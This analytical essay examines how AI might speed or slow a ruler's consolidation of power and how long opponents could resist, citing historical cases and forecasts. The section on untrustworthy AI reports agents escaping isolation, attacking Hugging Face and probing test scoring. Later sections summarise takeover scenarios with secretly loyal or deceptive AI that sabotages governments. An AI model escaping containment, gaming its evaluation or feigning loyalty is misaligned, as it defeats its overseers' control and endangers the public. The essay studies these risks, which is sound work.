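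AI could also make leaked orders public sooner. The Xinjiang police bulletins of June 2017 did not reach the public until November 2019. AI can help journalists translate such documents, connect the names in them and look for inconsistencies, but an official still has to risk leaking them, and closer supervision by AI would raise that risk. A ruler can also dismiss a genuine order as an AI-made forgery, so opponents would need a trusted newspaper or court to confirm it.

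Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to make it much easier to find the truth. She thinks the information available to journalists and supreme courts may matter more for limiting power than what reaches the general public. She also expects the powerful to stay ahead, because they will have more data and better models. If she is right, opponents could become better informed than any previous resistance movement and still fall further behind the ruler.

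### Persuasion as a tool for both sides

In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donation result may be the more useful to opponents. Strikers need money for food and rent, and prisoners need lawyers. A movement that could raise three times as much with the same number of conversations could support a longer strike. But giving money in an experiment is much safer than giving it to a banned organisation, so the effect might be far smaller under a dictatorship.

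A ruler could use the same systems to justify the seizure of power, discourage strikers or divide the opposition. The ruler would also control state television and could block rival messages. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, the side that could reach more people would probably benefit more.

Neither side could win just by persuading people one at a time, because private persuasion does not create common knowledge. Opponents need something public to create it, such as Lee's livestream or the unanimous vote in Seoul.

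### Strikes when machines do the work

Chenoweth said in a Belfer Center podcast that a government becomes very vulnerable when the people it relies on begin to doubt that cooperating is in their own interest. A strike uses this dependence without requiring anyone to face soldiers in a square.

Resistance can also work quickly. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The legal government fled, and the unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike. Millions stopped work, and Berlin lost its trams, gas and most of its electricity. Senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

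AI would first weaken such resistance among office workers. Software could have drafted Kapp's decrees and processed his payments if he had controlled the ministries' systems, although the central bank could still have denied him access to its own. Trams, gas works and power stations would have been harder to run without their staff. AI that could do only office work would not have replaced the nurses who joined a Hong Kong hospital strike during the Covid pandemic. The strikers demanded that the government close the border with mainland China, and it closed all but three of the checkpoints.

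A strike may keep most of its force until automation is nearly complete. Suppose a port needs 1,000 workers and machines take over 900 of the jobs. If the port can't run without the other 100 workers, they can still close it, and each of them has more leverage. But the ruler has only 100 people to bribe, threaten or replace. The workers would find it harder to stay anonymous, and fewer families would have a direct stake in their strike. Once machines can do the last 100 jobs too, the workers lose this leverage.

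Hadshar argues that this loss would be hard to make up. A government can lock people up, but it can't take their ability to work and use it without them. People living on state payments have nothing similar to withhold, and the government can stop the payments. She expects governments to share some of the wealth from automation, but thinks this would protect people less reliably than the power to strike.

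### Who can still use good AI after a seizure

How much AI helps opponents depends mainly on whether they can get it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, opponents would always have capable AI, and exclusive access to any given level of capability would last only months.

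How much a four-month gap matters depends on how long consolidation takes. If it took 24 months, opponents would have 20 months left to use a model as good as the ruler's first one, though the ruler would have moved on to a better one by then. If it took six months, they would have only two months left. If a plotter had arranged control of the army's AI in advance and needed only a few days, consolidation would be over long before opponents had such a model.

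For translation, summaries and legal drafts, a model that is four months old is nearly as useful as the newest one. The delay matters more in hacking, where a slightly better system may find a weakness that an older one would miss. Epoch's estimate also can't measure how far ahead companies' unreleased models are. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argues that the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one and, for perhaps a year, be the only project with the best systems. The open models' short delay offers little reassurance about that situation.

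Most people use AI through an account with a company, and a ruler could order companies in the country to close opponents' accounts or hand over their conversations. A foreign company might refuse, but the ruler could block its service. Opponents who had already downloaded an open model could keep using it on their own computers, and smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. But these opponents would still need a network to talk to each other.

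Rulers have often cut communications networks during a crisis. Egypt's government shut down nearly all internet access for five days in early 2011, but the protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Myanmar's army disrupted the internet on the morning of its 2021 coup and later cut access every night for weeks. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reports that the army also used Western-made surveillance technology against the resistance. In Nepal, a ban on social media helped start an uprising.

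A shutdown also harms the ruler. It stops businesses from taking payments, shows everyone that the government is worried, and leaves the government's AI far fewer messages to read. A ruler could reduce this harm by keeping state offices and approved companies online while cutting off everyone else. A country that already filters its internet closely could do this much more easily than South Korea could have in 2024.

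Opponents would also have far less computing power. By Todd's early-2025 figures, AI that reads and writes as much as a person costs about $1 an hour. At that price, a movement with $1 million could buy the equivalent of 500 full-time assistants for a year, many more than it could otherwise hire, while a government with $1 billion could buy 500,000.

The number of AI assistants that opponents have matters most for tasks that require a limited amount of work. A few hundred would be enough to translate an appeal or prepare legislators for an emergency vote, however many the government had. The ratio between the two sides matters more where each has to outdo the other, such as in attacking and defending computers or competing for attention online. Opponents would therefore gain most from AI in tasks that a ruler cannot undo by spending more.

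## What could keep consolidation slow

A new ruler with weak opponents may still have to wait to secure power. Elections come on fixed dates, government offices take time to change how they work, and garrisons far from the capital may refuse the new ruler's orders. Consolidation takes as long as its slowest necessary task, so any of these delays could matter more than how quickly AI finds opponents.

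### Amending a constitution, or going round it

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he finds it hard to see how an executive coup in the United States could lead quickly to full control, because lasting changes to the constitution take so long. Congress can normally propose an amendment only if two-thirds of each house agrees, and three-quarters of the states, currently 38, must then ratify it. Voters elect about a third of the Senate every two years. A party with 53 of the 100 senators would need 14 more for a two-thirds majority. Even with very strong results, gaining five seats at every election, it would need three elections, spanning four years.

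The states have sometimes ratified amendments quickly. In 1971 they took about three months to approve the one that lowered the voting age to 18. But they took almost four years, from 1947 to 1951, to approve the one that stops anyone from being elected president more than twice. A president attempting an executive coup would probably want to repeal that limit more than any other part of the constitution, and would have to do so before their second term ended.

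AI could help the president win votes. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, imagines AI doing the work of ten people to figure out how to win over each member of Congress. Davidson adds that whoever controlled the most capable AI might have a large share of the country's income to spend and could offer members new jobs in their districts. But he also says that people tend to trust sources they have known for years, and a clever system might not build that trust much faster than a person could. Better campaigning would also not bring the next election forward.

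A ruler can also bypass the constitution. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the government set up a new legislative body of doubtful legality, pressed the courts to accept it and used it to replace the old one. The process took months. In April 1999 Hugo Chávez held a referendum on calling a constituent assembly, and the country had a new constitution by December. In May 2017 his successor, Nicolás Maduro, called another assembly, which took over the powers of the opposition-controlled legislature in August.

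In Davidson's other shortcut, a president rushes to automate the army, keeps personal control of the machines, and uses them for a military coup. Constitutional delays would then matter only if the president wanted to look lawful. But openly breaking the law gives officials and soldiers a clear reason to refuse orders, as President Yoon found in South Korea. Davidson thinks a very capable AI system might reduce this risk to the president by predicting how the public would react to each move and suggesting moves that are easy to defend. He doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but he doesn't rule it out.

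### How quickly organisations adopt AI

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made it in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and restated it that September in their newsletter of the same name. They argue that developers first have to turn a capable model into useful products, then people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has limits on its speed, and many of these lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

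Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which happens when people use it in their work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. A ruler could therefore give every ministry an AI system and find a year later that the ministries work much as they did before.

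Adoption data from 2026 are mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022. At companies that integrated AI deeply, profitability falls before it rises, and AI has had little effect on productivity so far. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines how firms use ChatGPT, likewise warns against assuming that rapid adoption immediately transforms productivity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, but many other sectors face substantial obstacles to adoption.

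The power and water companies that a ruler has to keep running may be among the slower adopters of AI. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people working in critical infrastructure said that five-year planning cycles and four-year regulatory cycles held them back. Meanwhile, some staff used AI tools without their employers' approval. A new ruler might find that many employees already know how to use AI, but on systems the ruler does not control.

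Adopting AI for programming took more than a year even at Anthropic, an AI developer using its own product, which is about as favourable a case as one could find. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the code merged into its software before February 2025 in the low single digits. By May 2026 the share was reportedly more than 80 percent, according to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026). People still decided which research problems mattered.

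People who expect rapid diffusion think future systems will behave differently from these tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews their argument that sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are laws, habits and disagreements between people. They have kept to this position. Their *at a glance* lists a June 2026 essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and one from August on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

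A ruler can remove some obstacles that companies face, for example by dismissing managers who object, ignoring privacy law and accepting mistakes that harm the public. But a ruler's orders still take time to carry out. In February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. The same applies to a ruler who breaks into opponents' phones or floods their meetings with fake participants, which takes only a small team. Running tax offices and prisons without the present staff, however, requires changing large organisations. By this reasoning, AI would help a new ruler to harm opponents well before it allowed the ruler to govern without officials.

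### Machines, chips and power

Reading a population's messages takes little hardware. In the earlier example, 60 million people each wrote and received 3,000 tokens a day, which comes to 180 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million a second. If a server with eight AI chips could read 20,000 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a medium-sized open model, about 100 servers could handle the average load. Three times as many would handle busy hours, use a few megawatts of electricity and fit in a single ordinary data centre.

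Replacing people's physical work takes far more equipment, and a shortage of capable robots would hold a ruler back for years. Building the industry behind AI is slow too. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had requested its grid connection nearly five years earlier. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers.

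Determined buyers can sometimes avoid the queues. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers. A ruler could move faster still by seizing existing data centres. AI might speed up design and permit applications for new ones, but turbines and transformers would still have to come from factories with long waiting lists.

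These figures suggest that limits on physical supply would hardly delay surveillance of messages, but would prevent a ruler from building an automated police force or a chip industry from scratch within two years. If the ruler relied on a few data centres, the workers who supply their electricity would also have some of the leverage that Berlin's utility workers had in 1920.

### Foreign suppliers

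Most countries buy their AI chips and much of their software abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists export controls on advanced chips among the things that could slow AI development and deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan think such controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A ruler could download an open model and run it on chips the country already had. Foreign governments could therefore do more to slow a ruler from automating the whole state than to stop the police from using AI to read messages.

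A ruler who rents computing power from a foreign company can lose it at short notice, but may also be able to move their data elsewhere quickly. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

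After officers took power in Niger in July 2023, Nigeria cut off a supply that provided about 70 percent of Niger's electricity, and other West African governments closed their borders and imposed sanctions. The junta survived, and the regional bloc lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. The power cut would have been much more dangerous for a ruler who depended on data centres than for one who depended on soldiers.

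Davidson expects little from foreign pressure. He told 80,000 Hours that sanctions rarely restore democracy after a coup, even in very weak countries. Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 removals in Svolik's count. Wiblin suggested that other governments might act sooner if they expected AI to make the new ruler's control permanent. Davidson agreed that they would be more motivated to undo a seizure of power in the United States than in a small country, but said that doing so would be much harder and that US nuclear weapons would deter them.

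### Armies and governments outside the capital

People who seized power in part of a country, even its capital, have often still had to fight for the rest. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in about two days in November 1917, but did not take Vladivostok until October 1922. The Spanish officers who rebelled in July 1936 failed in Madrid and Barcelona, and needed almost three years of war to win the country. In both cases, opponents in the rest of the country had their own troops, weapons and sources of food.

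Regional governments can also cause delay without fighting. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, most of which answer to a city, county or state. When President Trump tried to deploy National Guard troops around Chicago in October 2025, Illinois sued, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. Someone seizing power might ignore such a ruling, but the soldiers and local police would know about it.

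AI could make distant officials easier to control where they already depend on national computer systems. A ruler could watch provincial spending from the capital, compare governors' reports with other records, and stop the salaries of officials who disobeyed. These methods would be much less effective against a province that collected its own taxes, and would hardly work at all against an armed group with its own territory.

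### Myanmar since February 2021

Myanmar's junta acquired a lot of surveillance technology but still failed to control much of the country. The table draws on reporting by Reuters, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Justice For Myanmar, along with a BBC study of who held which territory.

| Date | Surveillance | Control of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Under the elected government, phone companies receive orders to install interception equipment. The capital, Naypyidaw, gets 335 Chinese-made cameras in a system that can recognise faces and number plates. | The elected government is in office. |
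| February 2021 | The new junta disrupts the internet and suspends privacy protections. | Millions protest or strike. |
| 2021–22 | Authorities begin camera projects in at least five more cities. | Armed resistance groups form across the country. |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | | Three ethnic armies capture towns and trade routes near China. |
| Mid-2024 | The junta blocks most virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. | In August it loses Lashio, the seat of a regional army command. |
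| December 2024 | | It loses a second regional command. The BBC study finds it fully controls 21 percent of the territory. |
| 2025 | Police check travellers and hotel guests against a central database of wanted people. | The army regains some towns, including Lashio. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | | The junta holds elections, but no voting takes place in 65 of the 330 townships. |

The first surveillance equipment arrived before the coup. The junta kept the three largest cities, Yangon, Mandalay and Naypyidaw, and surveillance probably helped by making underground groups there easier to find. But cameras in Naypyidaw could not help the junta control the hills near the borders, where ethnic armies had fought the central government for decades. Those armies had weapons, local administrations and places to train the young people who fled the cities.

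The junta also ran short of soldiers. In 2023 the researcher Ye Myo Hein estimated for the United States Institute of Peace that the armed forces had about 150,000 personnel, including around 70,000 combat soldiers. He also estimated that they had lost at least 21,000 people to deaths, injuries, desertion and defection since the coup. In February 2024 the junta began enforcing conscription, which gave it more men, though it had no reason to trust them.

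Foreign suppliers both helped and hindered the junta's consolidation. The Norwegian phone company Telenor decided to leave Myanmar while under pressure to activate interception equipment. In March 2022 it completed the sale of its network to buyers that included a local company with links to the army, so its departure may have made interception easier. Documents leaked from the Chinese company Geedge Networks in 2025 showed that its filtering equipment was installed in data centres across Myanmar. China also pressed ethnic armies to stop fighting, and one of them handed the city of Lashio back to the junta in April 2025. That pressure did more to restore the junta's hold on the city than any surveillance system.

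Myanmar shows that a regime can watch its main cities for years without being able to govern the rest of the country. But it is not a test of advanced AI. With a system that could read every intercepted message, the regime would have caught more organisers in the cities, and autonomous drones might eventually have helped it in the hills. The army was slow to use even existing small drones. It still relied mainly on aircraft and artillery when resistance fighters were dropping bombs from adapted commercial models, though by 2025 it was flying many drones of its own.

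### When the ruler cannot trust the AI

Dictators often get bad information because their officials are afraid to report failure. An AI system has no career to protect, but it may still misreport. In a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors call for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, *towards science ai agent reliability*, 2026). Mistakes could also be harder to notice when one model does the work of thousands of officials, since every copy may make the same mistake and none would correct it.

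The data may mislead the ruler. In a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that machine learning could reinforce an autocrat's errors, because it learns from people who hide what they think. A ruler who saw complaints disappear from monitored messages might conclude that people were content when they had only become more careful about what they wrote.

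AI agents may also go beyond their orders. OpenAI's August 2026 incident report describes an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. A separate investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

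Nothing suggests that the agents wanted political power. But their developer, which has some of the world's best AI engineers, needed a week after the attack ended to work out that they were responsible. A ruler's ministries would probably take longer. The agents' interest in the scoring also suggests that if a ruler rewards AI systems for the number of conspirators they find, the systems might learn to produce convincing cases against innocent people. Those cases would add to the false alarms that any search of a large population creates.

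In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was able to postpone the release, and after the Hugging Face incident it also paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. A new ruler whose police already depended on such a model could not safely switch it off for that long.

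Someone else might also hack the ruler's AI or build a secret loyalty into it, and a system with its own goals might only pretend to be loyal. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that such a system could help someone seize power, encourage them to put AI in charge of the army and later take power for itself. He compares this with the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local groups defeat one another until the Spanish were strong enough to rule them all. In that scenario, AI would make the ruler's consolidation look fast, but the ruler would later lose power to it.

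A cautious ruler would respond to these risks by testing the systems for longer and keeping people in important posts, which would preserve much of the ruler's dependence on subordinates. A desperate ruler might skip the tests, because a possible coup next month is a greater threat than a system that may fail in three years.

### Whether AI makes authoritarian states less secure

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He uses "a-legality" for conduct that the law can't classify as either legal or illegal. He thinks autonomous AI systems are acquiring a-legal power, because the law governs people by giving them reasons to obey, and AI systems don't respond to such reasons.

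He gives four grounds for his claim about authoritarian states:

- AI crosses borders easily, so even a strong security service remains exposed to hacking and to agents operating from abroad.
- A state can frighten or imprison a person, but it cannot punish an AI agent, which may also copy itself or move elsewhere.
- Such states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which AI systems can only simulate.
- Competition in AI ties these states to the booms and crashes of the world economy, while automation leaves them with more unemployed and angry citizens.

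One reply is that a ruler needs only adequate control. Rulers have never had perfect control over their generals, yet many have stayed in power until they died. A ruler does not need to punish a disobedient AI system if technicians can shut it down or retrain it, and simulated loyalty is enough if the system follows orders. The changes in Veitch's economic argument may also take many years, and a new ruler could finish consolidating power before they happen.

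This reply is persuasive for ordinary work such as sorting files. It is less persuasive for weapons, because a system that acts loyal in every test may still stop obeying in a crisis unlike any of them, and there may be no time to retrain it. Shutting a system down also works only if the ruler notices the problem and can manage without it.

The earlier model of a ruler's risk shows how both sides could be right. With a starting hazard of 4 percent a month that fell to zero over 24 months, the ruler had a 38 percent chance of removal. If AI halved the starting hazard by replacing unreliable officers, but added a constant 0.5 percent monthly risk that someone subverts the AI and uses it to remove the ruler, the chance of removal over those 24 months would fall to 30 percent. But the new risk would continue after that, adding up to about 6 percent a year, or 45 percent over the following decade.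 These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could protect a ruler during the first two years and still prevent the lasting security that marks the end of consolidation.

### Comparing the delays

Different rulers face different delays. A president who already runs a centralised state has few rival armies to defeat and may be held back mainly by law and by how quickly government offices can change. The leader of a junta in a divided country can ignore the constitution but may face years of fighting outside the capital. The confidence ratings in the table are rough judgements about AI's effect.

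| Delay | How long it has taken | AI's likely effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the US constitution | From about three months to almost four years for ratification in the two examples, plus several elections to win the necessary majorities | Small. Better campaigning does not change election dates. | High |
| Going round a constitution | About three to eight months in Venezuela | Moderate. AI can draft measures and plan moves, but courts and soldiers still have to go along with them. | Medium |
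| Changing how offices work | One to four years for coding assistants, with planning cycles of four or five years in critical infrastructure | Potentially large for desk work if the ruler forces the change, and smaller elsewhere | Low |
| Building chip factories and power supplies | About three and a half years for TSMC's factory and nearly five for a typical US power project | Small within two years, though a ruler can seize existing data centres | Medium |
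| Replacing foreign suppliers | Weeks to move stored data, but years to build a chip industry | Large for software, because open models are available, and small for chips | Medium |
| Defeating forces outside the capital | Almost three years in Spain, about five in Russia, and still unfinished after more than five and a half in Myanmar | Small against armed groups with territory, unless the ruler has effective autonomous weapons | Medium |
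| Learning whether the AI can be trusted | No good historical comparison | Uncertain. AI can help with testing, but the ruler also has to trust the AI that does the tests. | Low |

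## Estimates of how long resistance would remain possible

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of how long people could still reverse an AI-assisted seizure of power. The nearest substitutes are fictional scenarios with dates, estimates of how quickly robots could multiply, and arguments about how long a regime could last once secure.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI strategic advice as tools for taking or keeping power. He notes that today's autocrats still need people to carry out their orders. In an earlier statement quoted in *AI 2027*, he expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. These dates indicate when a plotter might have such AI, but not how long a new ruler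 would remain vulnerable.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario splits in October 2027, when a committee of officials and executives decides whether the fictional company OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, an AI system that some of the company's researchers think is working against them. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

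In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. By December, cabinet members, military leaders and powerful legislators can talk to it, and most do for hours every day. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps gaining influence through advice and lobbying. The scenario describes December, about two months after the vote, as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

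The AI waits until mid-2030 to kill humanity because it loses very little by delaying and could lose everything if an attempt failed. The usurper in this ending is an AI, so the two months are a poor guide to how long a human dictator would need. But the ending shows how an open takeover could come years after resistance had become hopeless.

In the "slowdown" ending, humans hold power. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer models. In November 2027 the president merges rival American projects into OpenBrain, and a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials gains formal control of its AI. Some members fantasise about taking over the world but worry that their allies or the AI would betray them. Plotting is also harder because every member can read the others' conversations with the AI. The committee allows a fair election in 2028.

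*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or uses it to end democracy. If it chose to end democracy, it could probably stay in power indefinitely. The scenario suggests that its members would most likely have settled this conflict among themselves in 2028, and that by 2030 each would know whether their hold on power was stable, even if outsiders did not. Counting from November 2027, the conflict would last at most about 13 months if it ended in 2028, or a little over two years if it took until 2030. During that time, a member could warn the press or Congress. If the committee were divided, the AI would not work for one side alone, so Congress could still have real influence.

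An established regime also falls in this ending. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and democratic elections follow. China's leaders had looked secure while the AI they had relied on for years appeared to obey them, but that AI had secretly made a deal with its American counterpart.

### Two slower scenarios

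The AI Futures Project's story about a chief executive who takes over quietly has a longer timetable. His ally becomes president in January 2029, 17 months after he has the AI's training altered. Replacing the other presidential advisers then takes an unspecified time. The public learns who is really in charge gradually, at a pace the AI has chosen to minimize protest.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes a six-year scenario. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council, and Apex gets three of the seats. In 2032 the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he goes ahead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives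 could take over the council by themselves, but they already get the decisions they want.

This scenario takes longer because the executives' power grows with the economy. AI companies first have to become the government's main source of tax revenue, and people have to come to rely on AI for news and advice. Three years in, a president is still trying to stop them. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, so the six years are an illustration, not a forecast.

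### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that people planning their work on AI risk should switch to watching for the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. He thought this point might come years before an obvious milestone such as the deployment of superhuman AI.

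The window of resistance ends for a new ruler's opponents at the point of no return. That point could come before the seizure is visible, as it nearly does in the chief executive's story, and it could come at different times for different opponents. A court might lose its ability to stop the ruler in the first week, while a general with loyal troops might keep his for a year.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kokotajlo's essay objected that it treats a gradual loss of influence as a single event. Kokotajlo had acknowledged that the loss might take several years, but the commenter thought the essay should have made this its main idea and treated the single date as a rough approximation.

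An estimated date for the point of no return means little without the threshold used to define it. In the 24-month example from the earlier model of a ruler's risk, the ruler's chance of ever being removed starts at 38 percent. It drops below 10 percent after about 13 months, below 5 percent after 16 and below 1 percent after 21. Any of these thresholds could reasonably define the point of no return.

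### How fast robots could multiply

A ruler who wanted to govern without people's cooperation would need machines to do their physical work. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in which AI could speed up physical production:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology and all mental work automated, the factories and robots could build a copy of themselves about once a year.
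3. Very small machines assemble products and more machines, which could make growth faster still.

Some readers thought these estimates too cautious. One commenter on *The industrial explosion* cited David Manheim's objection that it assumes workers' abilities are normally distributed. If the best workers are many times better than average, AI that taught everyone to work like them would raise output by more than that assumption implies. Another commenter saw no reason why machines should not reproduce faster than living things. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, the limits that natural resources might set, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of growth.

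A doubling time gives a useful estimate only when combined with a target number of robots. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 capable robots and the number doubles every year. It would take about two years to reach 37,500, which might replace a police force of 150,000, and about ten years to reach ten million, enough to replace much of a large country's manual labour. If the number doubled every week, the same targets would take about two weeks and ten weeks.

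Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) give much slower figures in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, based on current production, wartime factory conversions and the supply of parts. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, they estimate that new factories would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though converting a Western car plant might take six to ten months. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would also run short, because the current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

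Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. But they assume that people still manage the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. AI management and robots building robots are both central to Davidson and Hadshar's argument.

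The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as an end point for this process in her conversation with Asterisk. She calls AI self-sufficient when it controls enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without human work. A ruler with such a system would have nothing to fear from a strike. But rulers can be secure long before that, since they can import goods and force people to work. The time needed to reach self-sufficiency is therefore closer to an upper limit on how long consolidation could take than to an estimate of it.

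### How long a secure regime could last

The longest published estimates concern what happens after power has been consolidated. "AGI and Lock-in" (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could preserve an institution's goals almost perfectly. Computers could store the goals in many places and correct copying errors, and AI systems could check one another against the stored versions. According to the paper, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

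That argument starts after the struggle for power is settled. A new dictator could have the technology to rule for a million years and still lose power in a military coup within months.

MacAskill's 2025 essay "Persistent Path Dependence" argues that events in the coming decades could shape the future almost permanently, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, rulers might live far longer, and whoever settled other star systems first might be able to hold them. This is a reason to care about the outcome of a seizure of power, but it doesn't show how quickly that outcome would become fixed.

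### Comparing the published figures

| Work | Starting event | End point | Duration | Basis | Assumptions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A committee votes to keep using a suspect AI | Humans lose their last plausible chance of control | About 2 months | Scenario | Superhuman, disloyal and widely trusted |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A committee gains formal control of the leading AI | Members know whether their hold is stable | Up to 13 months, or a little over 2 years | Scenario | Superhuman and obedient to the committee |
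| AI Futures Project, chief executive's takeover | He has the AI's training altered | His ally becomes president | 17 months | Scenario | Secretly loyal to him, and no audit finds out |
| 80,000 Hours | AI matches human researchers | Executives could take over the governing council | About 6 years | Stylised illustration | Subtly favours one company as it spreads through the economy |
| Kokotajlo | Point of no return | Obvious milestones in AI | Possibly years | Conceptual argument | Increasingly powerful |
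| *The industrial explosion*, first stage | AI begins directing human workers | Physical output has grown tenfold | A few years | Economic argument | Able to manage workers very well |
| *The industrial explosion*, second stage | Factories run without people | They have doubled in number | About 1 year | Economic and engineering argument | Does all mental work and controls capable robots |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand for capable robots surges | Output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | 3 years | Past production surges and parts supply | Good enough to run the robots, but people manage production |
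| "AGI and Lock-in" | A dominant institution is set up | It stops pursuing its original goals | Millions to trillions of years | Theoretical argument | Human-level or better, with stable goals |

None of these figures measures the time from a visible seizure of power to the point when people inside the country can no longer reverse it, so averaging them or treating them as the two ends of a range would be a mistake.

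Even within one story, choosing a different starting event can completely change the estimate. The chief executive's takeover lasts 17 months if measured from when he has the training altered. If measured from when his ally becomes president, it lasts only as long as he needs to replace the other advisers. It can't be measured from an open seizure of power, because he never makes one. The estimates also involve goals of different scale. "AGI and Lock-in" describes an institution that dominates the world, whereas a dictator needs to control only one country.

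### Testing the two months in *AI 2027*

Robots play no part in the two months between the committee's vote and the loss of human control. The special industrial zones where AI designs and builds robots appear only in 2028. Slower robot production would therefore not change the December 2027 date.

That date depends on how quickly senior officials come to rely on Agent-5. In the scenario, they use it for hours a day within weeks of its internal release, partly because they fear falling behind China. If they took a year to trust it that much, resistance would remain possible until about the end of 2028. If they took one to four years, as programmers did to adopt coding assistants, it would remain possible until some time between late 2028 and late 2031. The comparison is rough, since a few hundred officials can adopt a new tool much faster than a whole profession.

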